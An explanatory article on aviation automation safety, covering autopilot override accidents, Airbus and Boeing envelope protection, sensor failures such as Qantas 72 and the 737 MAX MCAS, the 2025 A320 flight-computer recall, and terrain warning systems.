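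Little in the cockpit drew attention to the stabiliser. The pilots normally heard a sound when they trimmed it electrically, but not when the autopilot trimmed it. Pilots looking ahead could not see the trim wheels or position markings, which were also hard to read in a dark cockpit.

The FAA describes the Japanese investigation as focused mainly on crew error, while FlightGlobal reported that it blamed both Airbus and China Airlines. FlightGlobal's account fits the recommendations better, because the commission asked for changes to how the autopilot disconnects, its trim protection and the warnings of stabiliser movement, as well as better training.

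### The warnings before Nagoya

Three earlier crews had pushed against an Airbus autopilot in the same way and survived. In March 1985, an A300 levelled off automatically while its crew wanted to keep descending. They pushed forward, the stabiliser moved to its nose-up limit, and the aircraft eventually pitched up to 24 degrees. In January 1989, a captain approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the go-around lever, as the first officer at Nagoya later did. His A300 pitched up more than 35 degrees and slowed to 94 knots before he recovered by turning the trim wheel.

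The third case, near Moscow in February 1991, was the most extreme. Air traffic control told the crew of an A310 to go around, and they pushed forward to reduce the climb angle the autopilot was commanding. When the autopilot disconnected, the nose rose to about 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dived and climbed steeply again, four times in all. The crew believed throughout that the autopilot was still on. They recovered partly because they accidentally activated the nose-down trim.

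Airbus responded in June 1993 with a service bulletin describing a modification to the flight control computers. The modification would let a push of more than 15 kilograms disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. But Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and no regulator had made it compulsory. China Airlines decided to wait until the computers needed repair, so the aircraft that crashed did not have the modification.

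The conflict at Nagoya began at 1,040 feet, well above the 400-foot limit. If the first officer pushed with more than 33 pounds of force, the modified autopilot would have disconnected while there was still time to retrim. France required a modification in August 1994. In November, the FAA gave US operators 10 days to revise their flight manuals and 60 days to modify the computers.

### How the cases led to the 2006 rule

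Those orders covered particular Airbus models. The general US rule did not address overrides, and the FAA set up a team to study how crews interact with automation. In its 1996 report, the team identified dangerous trim conditions as one of several problems with autopilots. In 1997, the FAA gave an advisory committee 18 months to review the rule. Recent accidents suggested that crews might not notice unsafe autopilot behaviour through their training, a failure alert, or a change in the aircraft's attitude or engine noise. The FAA had assumed they would when it certified every earlier autopilot, and it questioned that assumption in a policy issued in 1999, while the review continued.

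The final rule, *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (Federal Register, 2006), cited Nagoya and an American Airlines MD-11 that pitched up violently in July 1996, injuring four people, after the captain told the first officer to slow an autopilot descent. US accident investigators then asked for autopilots that prevent such upsets when pilots move the controls.

The French manufacturer Dassault objected to treating an override as a normal event, arguing that pilots are responsible for knowing their systems and using them properly. The FAA replied that training had not always stopped pilots from pushing against an engaged autopilot, so an override had to be safe whatever their reason. This classification matters because the strictest limit on the jolt when the autopilot disengages applies in normal conditions.

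The rule applies to new designs and some major changes to existing ones, so older autopilots could remain in service. The FAA calculated that the rule's benefits would justify its costs if it prevented seven accidents in 34 years.

### Is a warning enough?

In December 2014, lightning struck a Saab 2000 near Shetland, Scotland. The pilots believed the autopilot had disconnected, but it was still on. As they pulled the nose up, the autopilot trimmed it down to return to the selected altitude. The aircraft pitched 19 degrees nose-down, exceeded its maximum operating speed by 80 knots and came within 1,100 feet of the sea before climbing away, according to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO* (2016).

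The FAA told the AAIB that it knew of no other large airliner type without at least one of three protections:

- The autopilot disconnects when a pilot overrides it with force.
- The autopilot disconnects when a pilot uses the main pitch trim switch.
- The system stops trimming or disconnects when it detects a pilot's input opposing the trim.

The AAIB wanted both regulators to require that autopilots disconnect when the pilot applies significant force, and that trim not oppose the pilot. By May 2021, EASA had revised its guidance to say that trim should not run against the crew in a way that causes unacceptable motion. But because some autopilots have no force sensors, it also allowed manufacturers to address the hazard with an alert and a crew procedure. The AAIB called this "not adequate", arguing that the Saab incident had shown that alerts and procedures were not enough to counter a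 pilot's instinctive reactions. The international pilots' federation IFALPA wants both clear alerts and a way for crews to override automatic trim by hand.

Sweden's accident investigators objected on grounds of cost and proportion. SHK (2016) wrote that modifying a whole fleet is a "very invasive measure" and needs particularly serious safety concerns to justify it. This is a reasonable objection to modifying existing aircraft, but a weaker one to setting a standard for new aircraft. Automatic disconnection also has an advantage over an alert, because it works even if the crew have misunderstood what the autopilot is doing.

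EASA nevertheless issued an order on the Saab 2000 in 2018. In 2022, Britain ordered a change to the BAe 146 so that using the pitch trim switch disconnects its autopilot. The FAA said in June 2024 that it had adopted the AAIB's recommendation in the final draft of its revised guidance, now listed as *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*.

### The opposite danger

An autopilot that disengages too easily can also cause an accident. On 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines flight 401, a Lockheed TriStar, was approaching Miami at night when the light that confirms the nosewheel is down did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that altitude and tried to find the fault.

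US investigators concluded that one of the pilots, probably the captain as he turned in his seat, had accidentally pushed the control column. A force of about 15 pounds was enough to release the altitude hold. The rest of the autopilot stayed on, so there was no disconnection warning, and the aircraft began to descend gently. A chime sounded after it had lost 250 feet, but the crew did not react. They were still occupied with the light when the aircraft hit the Everglades. The crash killed 101 of the 176 people on board.

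No single force threshold prevents both kinds of accident. If the threshold is 15 pounds, a pilot can release a mode by leaning on the column. A higher threshold makes that error less likely, but it makes a pilot more likely to push against the autopilot without releasing it. At 33 pounds, a pilot can push with 30 pounds for half a minute while the autopilot stays on and trims the other way.

But designers can make both errors less dangerous. A warning that continues until a pilot cancels it makes an accidental disconnection easier to notice, and trim that stops when a pilot pushes on the controls makes a long override safer. The exact threshold matters less when an aircraft has both features.

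The TriStar accident also shows that a disconnection warning cannot cover every case, because the autopilot as a whole never disconnected. The FAA now advises a separate alert if the autopilot drops out of approach mode but stays engaged. For other mode changes, it asks manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew missed the change on their displays, and to add an alert if necessary.

### If the disengagement control fails

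Manufacturers must assess what would happen if a pilot pressed the disconnect button and the autopilot stayed on. If the assessment shows that the aircraft needs a second way to disconnect the autopilot, designers have to consider whether each pilot can reach it, whether it is independent of the button and whether it could fail unnoticed. The FAA has accepted a switch or bar on the autopilot's control panel, and the trim switch on the control wheel, but it does not accept pulling a circuit breaker. A manufacturer that relies on pilots being able to land by hand with the autopilot still engaged should demonstrate this in a flight test.

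A similar failure affected a BAe ATP, a twin-propeller airliner, as it was landing on the Isle of Man on 9 April 2021. The co-pilot tried to disconnect the autopilot but heard no tone and felt resistance in the controls, although the displays seemed to show that the autopilot was off. The commander took over, held down the synchronisation button on the control column, felt the controls come free and landed normally. The AAIB (2022) could not find a definite cause. The manufacturer identified one possible cause, that the autopilot's motors could stay connected to the controls after the autopilot disengaged. The operator later rewired its fleet so that either pilot could use the synchronisation button to override either autopilot.

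Five years earlier, another ATP crew had drawn the wrong conclusion from similar signs. As they approached Guernsey in a strong crosswind on 26 January 2016, the co-pilot repeatedly pressed the disengagement button. Neither pilot heard the alert, and the controls felt stiff. They abandoned the landing close to the ground, and both pushed forward as the nose rose. During the go-around, the link between the left and right elevators released, as it is meant to do when controls jam.

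Flight data showed that the autopilot had disconnected about 220 feet above the airport, and the AAIB (2016) found no technical defect that would explain the incident. Maintenance work had overwritten the cockpit voice recording, so investigators could not tell whether the alert had sounded. The pilots realised the autopilot was off only after they had levelled out at about 2,000 feet, and immediately switched it back on.

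## When do flight computers refuse a pilot's command?

Even with the autopilot off, the flight control computers on a fly-by-wire Airbus normally refuse any command that would take the aircraft past fixed limits, however hard the pilot pulls. Boeing's computers make the controls heavier near similar limits but let the pilot exceed them by using more force. Both designs depend on sensors, and false readings have caused computers to push the nose down while the pilots were pulling it up.

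### Hard limits on an Airbus

Envelope protection is the general name for functions that resist or refuse such commands. According to Airbus (2023), the company extended it to all the critical limits with the A320, which introduced digital fly-by-wire in 1988.

Each pilot has a sidestick, a small hand controller. By pulling it back, the pilot commands a load factor rather than a specific elevator position. Load factor is lift divided by weight, measured in g (1 g in level flight). By moving the stick sideways, the pilot commands a rate of roll. The computers move the control surfaces to produce what the pilot commanded, up to the limit.

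"Normal law" is Airbus's name for the rules that apply when everything is working. Code7700, a reference website for pilots, lists five protections in it. The figures below are typical of the A320.

| Quantity | Limit with the stick held fully over | After the pilot releases the stick |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 67 degrees | Returns to 33 degrees |
| Pitch | 30 degrees nose-up (less at low speed or with full flap), 15 degrees nose-down | Stays within the limits |
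| Load factor | 2.5 g to minus 1 g, or 2 g to zero with flaps out | Returns to about 1 g |
| Angle of attack | Just below the angle at which the wing stalls | Falls to a lower, safer angle |
| Speed | About 16 knots above the normal maximum | Returns to the normal maximum |

The bank limit closely matches the load limit. In a level turn, the load factor is 1 / cos(bank angle), or 2.56 g at 67 degrees. This is almost exactly the load the structure must carry without permanent damage. A steeper level turn would overload the aircraft, so the pilot loses little by being unable to make one.

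Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with it up to a critical angle, beyond which the airflow breaks away from the wing and lift falls, which is a stall. Suppose a pilot has the engines at idle and holds the stick fully back:

1. The aircraft slows. The computers raise the nose to maintain lift, so the angle of attack increases.
2. At a threshold called alpha prot, automatic trimming stops and the stick starts to command an angle of attack instead of a load factor. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft returns to alpha prot.
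3. At a higher angle, 9.5 degrees with the flaps retracted or 13 to 15 degrees with them out, autothrust applies full power, even if the pilots had switched it off.
4. The computers hold the wing at alpha max, just short of the stall. Pulling harder changes nothing.

If the engines cannot add thrust, the aircraft descends at alpha max, the highest angle of attack the computers allow, and the pilots can still control its roll. The older Airbus flying as China Airlines Flight 140 lacked the other protections, and a similar automatic burst of thrust helped push its nose up.

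### Soft limits on a Boeing

Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, beginning with the 777, follow what Airways, an aviation magazine, calls a "command, don't constrain" approach. If a 777 banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back with a force that would return the aircraft to 30 degrees. The pilot can overpower this force, and turning the wheel fully always moves the control surfaces fully. Near a stall, the control column shakes and becomes harder to pull, and the computers stop the pilot from trimming that extra force away. The pilot can still pull hard enough to stall the aircraft.

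Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Structures must withstand 1.5 times the limit load before they fail, and a pilot about to hit the ground might accept damage to the aircraft to use that margin. Supporters often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet off California in February 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive with loads that briefly reached about 5 g, and landed the badly damaged aircraft. At the bottom of a dive, 1 g of lift supports the aircraft's weight, so a 5 g pull-out leaves 4 g to curve the path upward. A 2.5 g pull-out leaves 1.5 g, so at the same speed it needs a curve about 2.7 times as wide. Opponents reply that a hard bank limit would probably have stopped the roll that began the dive.

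Supporters of hard limits argue that they are easier to use under pressure, because a pilot avoiding a mountain or another aircraft can pull the stick fully back at once and get nearly the best climb the wing can give. With soft limits, the pilot has to judge by feel how close the aircraft is to stalling, while frightened and short of time. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes protection as a third barrier, after automatic flight and the crew's awareness, for when pilots have lost track of the situation or must manoeuvre quickly.

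Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) credits envelope protection with a 90% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents on fly-by-wire aircraft than on others. Some of that difference probably comes from the better displays, engines and training that arrived with the same generation of aircraft. That generation also includes the 777 and 787, which have soft limits, so the figure supports envelope protection but cannot show that hard limits are better than soft ones. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a completed safety recommendation for new designs, accepts "hard or soft limits".

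### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways A320 struck a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust from both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. He had quickly started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, which kept the flight computers powered and in normal law.

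For the last 150 feet of the descent, the aircraft was slow enough for the angle-of-attack protection to be active. Sullenberger gradually pulled the stick back, reaching the stop in the last 50 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the protection let him do this without risking a stall. A stall at that height could have dropped the nose or a wing into the water.

The protection also weakened the aircraft's response to his stick, because its software damps a slow oscillation in which an aircraft trades speed for height and back again. The aircraft hit the water a few degrees below the angle of attack it could otherwise have reached in normal law. It was descending at 12.5 feet per second, about the rate of a normal approach before the flare and well above the 3.5 feet per second assumed when Airbus certified the aircraft for ditching. The impact tore open the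 underside of the rear fuselage.

Sullenberger later argued that raising the nose a little more would have softened the impact. He may be right, but without the computer's stall protection he would have had to judge by feel how far he could raise the nose without stalling, with no chance of a second attempt.

### Why protections drop away

A hard limit is safe only if the computers know where the aircraft is in relation to it. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* describes a "progressive degradation" on Airbus aircraft, in which failures remove the protections in stages:

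- **Alternate law** generally keeps the load factor limit but removes the hard limits on bank and angle of attack. Pilots get a stall warning and, in some cases, a nose-down tendency at low speed that they can overcome.
- **Direct law** links stick position to surface position, with no protections and no automatic trim.
- **Mechanical backup** gives the crew limited control through the trim wheel and, on many models, the rudder pedals, while they restore the computers.

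If the airspeed sensors disagree, the computers may be unable to determine whether the aircraft is about to stall or is flying too fast. Stall protection could then push the nose down for no reason, but removing it gives the pilots full control when their instruments may also be wrong.

That happened to Air France flight 447, an A330, over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law. One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up and kept pulling through repeated stall warnings. Normal law would have prevented the angle of attack from rising so far. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

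Airbus has since tried to keep more protection in place after failures. One change limits pitch in alternate law when the flaps and landing gear are up. It sets one maximum pitch angle for when the pilot holds the stick back and another, called θprot, for when the pilot releases it. Both vary with altitude. Airbus expects the limit to slow the loss of speed if a pilot pulls back on the stick inappropriately, but it does not replace the full stall protection. In early 2026, Airbus listed the change as installed on 20% of A320-family aircraft and no A330s.

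In another change, the computers calculate a backup speed from angle of attack, weight and load factor, without using the airspeed probes. This works because a wing at a given angle of attack produces a given amount of lift at only one indicated speed. The backup speed is accurate to about 15 knots. The computers can use it to check the remaining probes, and it can keep the autopilot available after two or even all three normal speed sources fail.

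### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, the flight computers of Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, twice pushed the nose down while still in normal law. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people on board. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending false values, including brief spikes in angle of attack. The autopilot disconnected, and two minutes later the nose dropped while the captain was flying by hand.

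For most measurements, the computers used the middle of three readings, as in the autoland example. They treated angle of attack differently because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way and outvote the left one. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with these safeguards:

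1. If either reading differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored both and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit's data for the rest of the flight.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the third sensor.

A spike shorter than one second, followed by another as the 1.2 seconds ran out, could pass through all three steps. In a simulation of the first pitch-down, Airbus used a true angle of attack of 2.3 degrees and a false reading of 50.6. The average of the two is about 26 degrees, far above the angle at which the wing stalls. The middle of the three readings would have been close to 2.3.

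Two functions then pitched the nose down together. The stall protection could add up to 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and a correction for the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed could add another 6. The captain pulled back immediately, but his stick had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft dropped 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in all before he recovered. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

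The first one threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

The ATSB found no other case of this design flaw affecting an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours. It judged the effect hazardous rather than catastrophic, and the limit for hazardous effects is about one event in 10 million hours. The design therefore met the numerical standard, even though its engineers had missed the flaw in reviews, simulations and tests.

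The same spikes were very unlikely to cause a pitch-down just before landing. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waited two seconds before acting, and the computers would have rejected the faulty unit by then. The high-speed correction worked only above Mach 0.65, with the flaps and landing gear up.

Investigators concluded that the air data unit had probably labelled the value of one measurement as another, but they could not find what triggered the fault. Airbus redesigned the calculation, and the maker of the unit agreed to improve its self-test.

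A voting system has the opposite weakness, because it can reject a correct sensor when two others are wrong in the same way. For the A330, Airbus had judged a simultaneous failure of two air data sources "extremely improbable". In November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar angles as it climbed out of Bilbao, Spain. The computers rejected the working sensor's readings and lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots had to keep pulling the stick back to stay level until they switched off one of the air data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law. Airbus and EASA then gave crews an emergency procedure for removing the protections in this way.

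### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was a software function on the Boeing 737 MAX that tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, the engine casings produced extra lift, so the pilot needed less force on the column as the aircraft approached a stall, but certification rules require the force to keep increasing. MCAS was meant to restore that increase, and it operated only in manual flight with the flaps up.

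Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It would act only when sensors showed both a high angle of attack and a high load factor, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Test flights in 2016 showed that the aircraft needed similar help at low speed. Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has less effect in slower air, and removed the load factor condition. MCAS then depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

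The safety assessment did not reflect changes to the design. *The Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the analysis Boeing had given the FAA still listed the 0.6-degree limit. Boeing had classified an unintended activation in ordinary flight as a major failure, two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly trim the aircraft back or cut power to the trim motor. Its simulator tests did not include the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

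On earlier 737s, pulling the column back triggered a switch that stopped automatic trim from pushing the nose down. MCAS was designed to work while a pilot was pulling, so it had to bypass that switch. The pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switch on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch, MCAS acted again.

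### Why the limit did not work

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation and not to the total. If the pilot takes out *c* degrees after each activation, the stabiliser's change from its starting position is:

nose-down change after *n* activations = *n* × (2.5 − *c*)

A pilot who removes the full 2.5 degrees every time stays level but has to keep doing it. If the pilot removes only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser is 1 degree further nose-down after one cycle, 2 after two and 3 after three. A fourth activation would take it to 5.5 degrees, but the available movement was just under 5, so the stabiliser reaches the end of its travel.

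MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second, so each activation took roughly 9 seconds. If the pilot then trims for 6 seconds and MCAS waits 5 seconds before activating again, a cycle lasts 20 seconds, and the stabiliser reaches the stop in little more than a minute. With the original limit of 0.6 degrees, and with the pilot correcting half of each movement, reaching the stop would take about 16 cycles. The smaller limit would have given the crew far more time, but it did not cap the total movement either.

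While the false reading stayed high, MCAS could repeat its command only after a pilot used the trim switch, which reset the system. Even a partial correction therefore made another activation possible.

### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. The captain countered MCAS's nose-down trim more than 20 times. He then gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the trim built up. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The night before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and survived by cutting power to the trim motor.

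On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The crew knew about MCAS from bulletins issued after the first accident, and they cut power to the trim. By then the stabiliser was well nose-down, and the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They restored power, apparently to use the electric trim, and MCAS activated again. The crash killed all 157 people on board, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346.

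### The redesign and the 2020 law

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second accident. In the version the FAA approved on 18 November 2020, the computers compare readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight, much as a two-channel autoland disconnects when its channels disagree.

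MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. It also cannot move the stabiliser beyond the point where the pilot can hold the nose up with the column alone. The second limit matters most because it holds even if both sensors give the same false reading. The FAA also required simulator training before pilots flew the aircraft again.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate the flight controls or change the aircraft's path without a pilot's command, and about how that system can fail. Safety assessments of significant design changes must consider the effect on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. The law also restricts the FAA from delegating decisions on critical new features to a manufacturer's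 own staff before it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

Another provision barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Shortly before the deadline, Congress exempted the last two MAX versions. In return, it required the entire MAX fleet to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for crews to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

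The law directly addresses how MCAS was expanded without a new assessment. It helps less with flaws like the one on Qantas 72, which the manufacturer could not have disclosed because nobody knew about it.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and the movement slightly injured 18 passengers and four flight attendants, according to the NTSB's account on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the path after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

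The suspected cause was one of the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into elevator and aileron movements. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, identified ELAC 2 as the source. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, reported that the upset occurred at the time of a probable switchover between the two computers.

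Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix, around half of the A320 family in service. EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to change the affected computers or their software before the next passenger flight. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the worst case was an elevator movement strong enough to overload the structure. The agency counted about 550 US aircraft that might need the work and estimated three hours' labour for each.

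The suspect software, L104, was meant to make the aircraft safer. It introduced the pitch limit in alternate law and kept other protections working after certain failures, according to Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024). Airlines solved the immediate problem by going back to the previous version, L103+, losing those additions.

A high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, in a computer's memory or processor. The particle probably did not come from a solar storm, because none was in progress that day. *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar research centre SIDC, describes a cosmic ray from outside the solar system as more plausible.

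Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that airliners rely mainly on redundancy, so that healthy channels outvote the one a particle has hit. Software can add protection by storing several copies of important values. On the A380's landing gear system, which Daniels helped to program, the software kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit reversed, and used the other two to repair a damaged one. He suspects that the new L104 software made the same hardware more vulnerable by adding a function that the other channels did not check and that lacked enough of this protection. That is an informed guess, since neither Airbus nor the investigators have published the mechanism.

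The NTSB has not reported a final cause. Its published account lists the ELAC software's design only as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft but allows later versions that Airbus approves.

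## What does the aircraft do about terrain?

An airliner's terrain warning system alerts the crew to a mountain ahead, but the pilots have to steer away from it. A conventional autopilot has no information about the ground ahead and will follow a path into it. As of December 2026, no airliner appears to have a certified system that takes control to avoid terrain, although some fighter jets have one.

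### How an airliner stays above the ground

The autopilot does not compare its targets with the ground. If a pilot selects 5,000 feet and a heading towards a 7,000-foot mountain, the autopilot goes to 5,000 feet and stays there.

Small aircraft can have the same limitation. In November, a US safety committee warned that some autopilots in private aircraft cannot combine the aircraft's position with terrain data (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*).

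Airliners avoid terrain mainly by staying above minimum altitudes set before the flight. US rules generally require aircraft flying on instruments to stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 4 nautical miles of their course, or 2,000 feet in mountainous areas. For an approach, designers survey the ground and publish a minimum altitude for each part of the route. The required clearance shrinks as the aircraft nears the runway, typically from 1,000 feet to 500 and then about 250.

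The flight management computer stores many of these altitudes with the route, so the path it calculates accounts for terrain indirectly. That protection ends when a pilot selects a heading or a rate of descent instead. Controllers who give an aircraft headings have their own chart of minimum altitudes, and their radar system can alert them if the aircraft goes too low.

Minimum altitudes work only if the altimeter reads correctly. On 23 May 2022, a controller at Paris Charles de Gaulle gave an Airbus A320 crew an air pressure of 1011 hectopascals instead of 1001. Each hectopascal of error changes the altitude reading by about 28 feet, so the aircraft was about 280 feet lower than its instruments showed. It was following a descent path based on air pressure, not a radio beam, and came within 6 feet of the ground almost a mile short of the runway before climbing away. The controller's system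 produced an alert. The aircraft's own terrain warning system, which is less sensitive near a runway, where aircraft have to descend to land, produced none.

### How a terrain warning works

The first terrain warning systems relied mainly on the radio altimeter. The FAA required US airlines to install them under a 1974 rule, and today's systems still include their functions. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria for the Installation Approval of a Terrain Awareness and Warning* (2000) lists the situations that trigger an alert:

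- The aircraft is descending too fast for its height.
- The ground below is rising too quickly towards the aircraft.
- The aircraft loses height after takeoff.
- It is close to the ground without its landing gear or flaps set for landing.
- It drops too far below the glide slope.

The radio altimeter points down, so these systems had a "blind spot" for steep ground ahead, according to *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*, a guide from the US National Business Aviation Association. On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, left its route after the crew selected the wrong radio beacon in the flight management computer. The warning sounded about 13 seconds before the aircraft hit a mountain. The pilots pulled up but did not retract the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that add drag and reduce lift. The accident killed 159 people.

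A system that could look ahead reached the market in 1996. According to its manufacturer, Honeywell Aerospace, engineers added satellite positioning and a worldwide terrain database to the original design. It works as follows:

1. The system takes the aircraft's horizontal position from satellite navigation or the flight management computer. Its height comes from the barometric altimeter, the radio altimeter, satellite navigation or a combination.
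2. It looks up that position in a database of terrain, obstacles and runways.
3. It projects the flight path forward and checks for a collision or too little clearance. It also checks whether the aircraft is dangerously below the normal path to the nearest runway.
4. Typically 60 seconds before a conflict, it issues a caution such as "Terrain ahead", according to Honeywell's *MK V & MK VII EGPWS Pilot Guide* (2000). The caution repeats every seven seconds.
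5. At about 30 seconds, it issues a warning: "Terrain, terrain, pull up". The crew must act immediately.
6. The pilot disconnects the autopilot, applies full thrust, levels the wings, retracts the speedbrakes and raises the nose, if necessary to the edge of a stall. The climb continues until the aircraft is clear.

A cockpit display also shows the terrain, so the crew can correct their path before any alert. The FAA intends this display for planning. When an alert sounds, pilots should start the escape maneuver before studying the display.

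### A ridge at 240 knots

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 240 knots, or 405 feet per second, towards a ridge whose crest is 800 feet above it. The caution sounds 4 nautical miles from the crest, and the warning sounds at 2.

If the crew respond to the caution, a gentle climb is enough to clear the crest. Even if they take 10 seconds to start climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, they gain 1,250 feet and pass 450 feet above it.

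If the pilots wait for the terrain warning, they need a much steeper climb. Assume the engines and the nose take 5 seconds to respond, and the aircraft then climbs at 4,000 feet per minute, or about 67 feet per second.

| Delay before the pilot acts | Time spent climbing | Height gained | Position at the crest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 22 seconds | 1,467 feet | 667 feet above |
| 8 seconds | 17 seconds | 1,133 feet | 333 feet above |
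| 13 seconds | 12 seconds | 800 feet | Level with the crest |
| 18 seconds | 7 seconds | 467 feet | 333 feet below |

The older system would have given this crew much less time. If the ground starts to rise one nautical mile before the crest, a radio altimeter cannot detect the slope until 15 seconds before the aircraft reaches the crest. Even with an instant warning and response, the aircraft would gain only about 670 feet and hit the ridge.

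Real crews do not always respond quickly. Warning computers record what the aircraft does for the first 10 seconds after an alert. In these recordings, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots responded most often to windshear alerts, followed by alerts for unsafe terrain clearance. The recordings miss slower responses, including some that would still have taken the aircraft over the ridge in this example.

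### Accidents before and after terrain warnings

Before 1975, the world's jet airliners had about eight controlled-flight-into-terrain accidents a year, according to the FAA. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) lists 8.3 million jet flights in 1975, which gives a rate of about one accident per million flights. At that rate, the 35.2 million flights in 2025 would have had about 34 such accidents.

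The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) made look-ahead systems compulsory for US airlines. It cited two studies of terrain accidents between 1985 and 1995, which found that the new system could have prevented 95% to 100% of them. Because the studies looked at past accidents, they could not test how those crews would have reacted to an earlier warning.

The later record is close to what they predicted. Over the past 20 years, the share of jet flights with both a flight management system and a terrain warning system rose from 68% to 99%, and the rate of fatal terrain accidents fell by 94%. Some of that drop is due to map displays and more accurate navigation, which arrived in the same cockpits. Airbus counts no fatal terrain accidents in the past decade among fly-by-wire jets, the newest generation.

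Controlled flight into terrain still happens, mostly to older or smaller aircraft. The *Safety Report Executive Summary and Safety Overview 2025* from IATA, the airlines' trade association, attributes 16% of fatal commercial accidents between 2016 and 2025 to it. The figures include propeller aircraft. One such accident in 2025, involving a turboprop in the region covering Russia and its neighbours, killed 48 people (IATA, 2026).

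### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. According to the final report by French investigators, BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the captain left the cockpit at 38,000 feet. The co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, then kept the door locked and deliberately flew the aircraft into the Alps.

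The co-pilot did this with the autopilot on. About half a minute after the captain left, he changed the selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100, the lowest an A320 accepts. One second later, the autopilot switched to open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. He then increased the selected speed in steps to 350 knots, the maximum.

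The aircraft descended for about ten minutes, mostly at around 3,500 feet per minute. The co-pilot did not answer the controllers, the cabin interphone or the knocking on the door. The terrain warning, "Terrain, terrain, pull up, pull up", sounded for the last 25 seconds. The aircraft hit a mountainside about 5,100 feet above sea level with the autopilot and autothrust still engaged. Everyone on board died.

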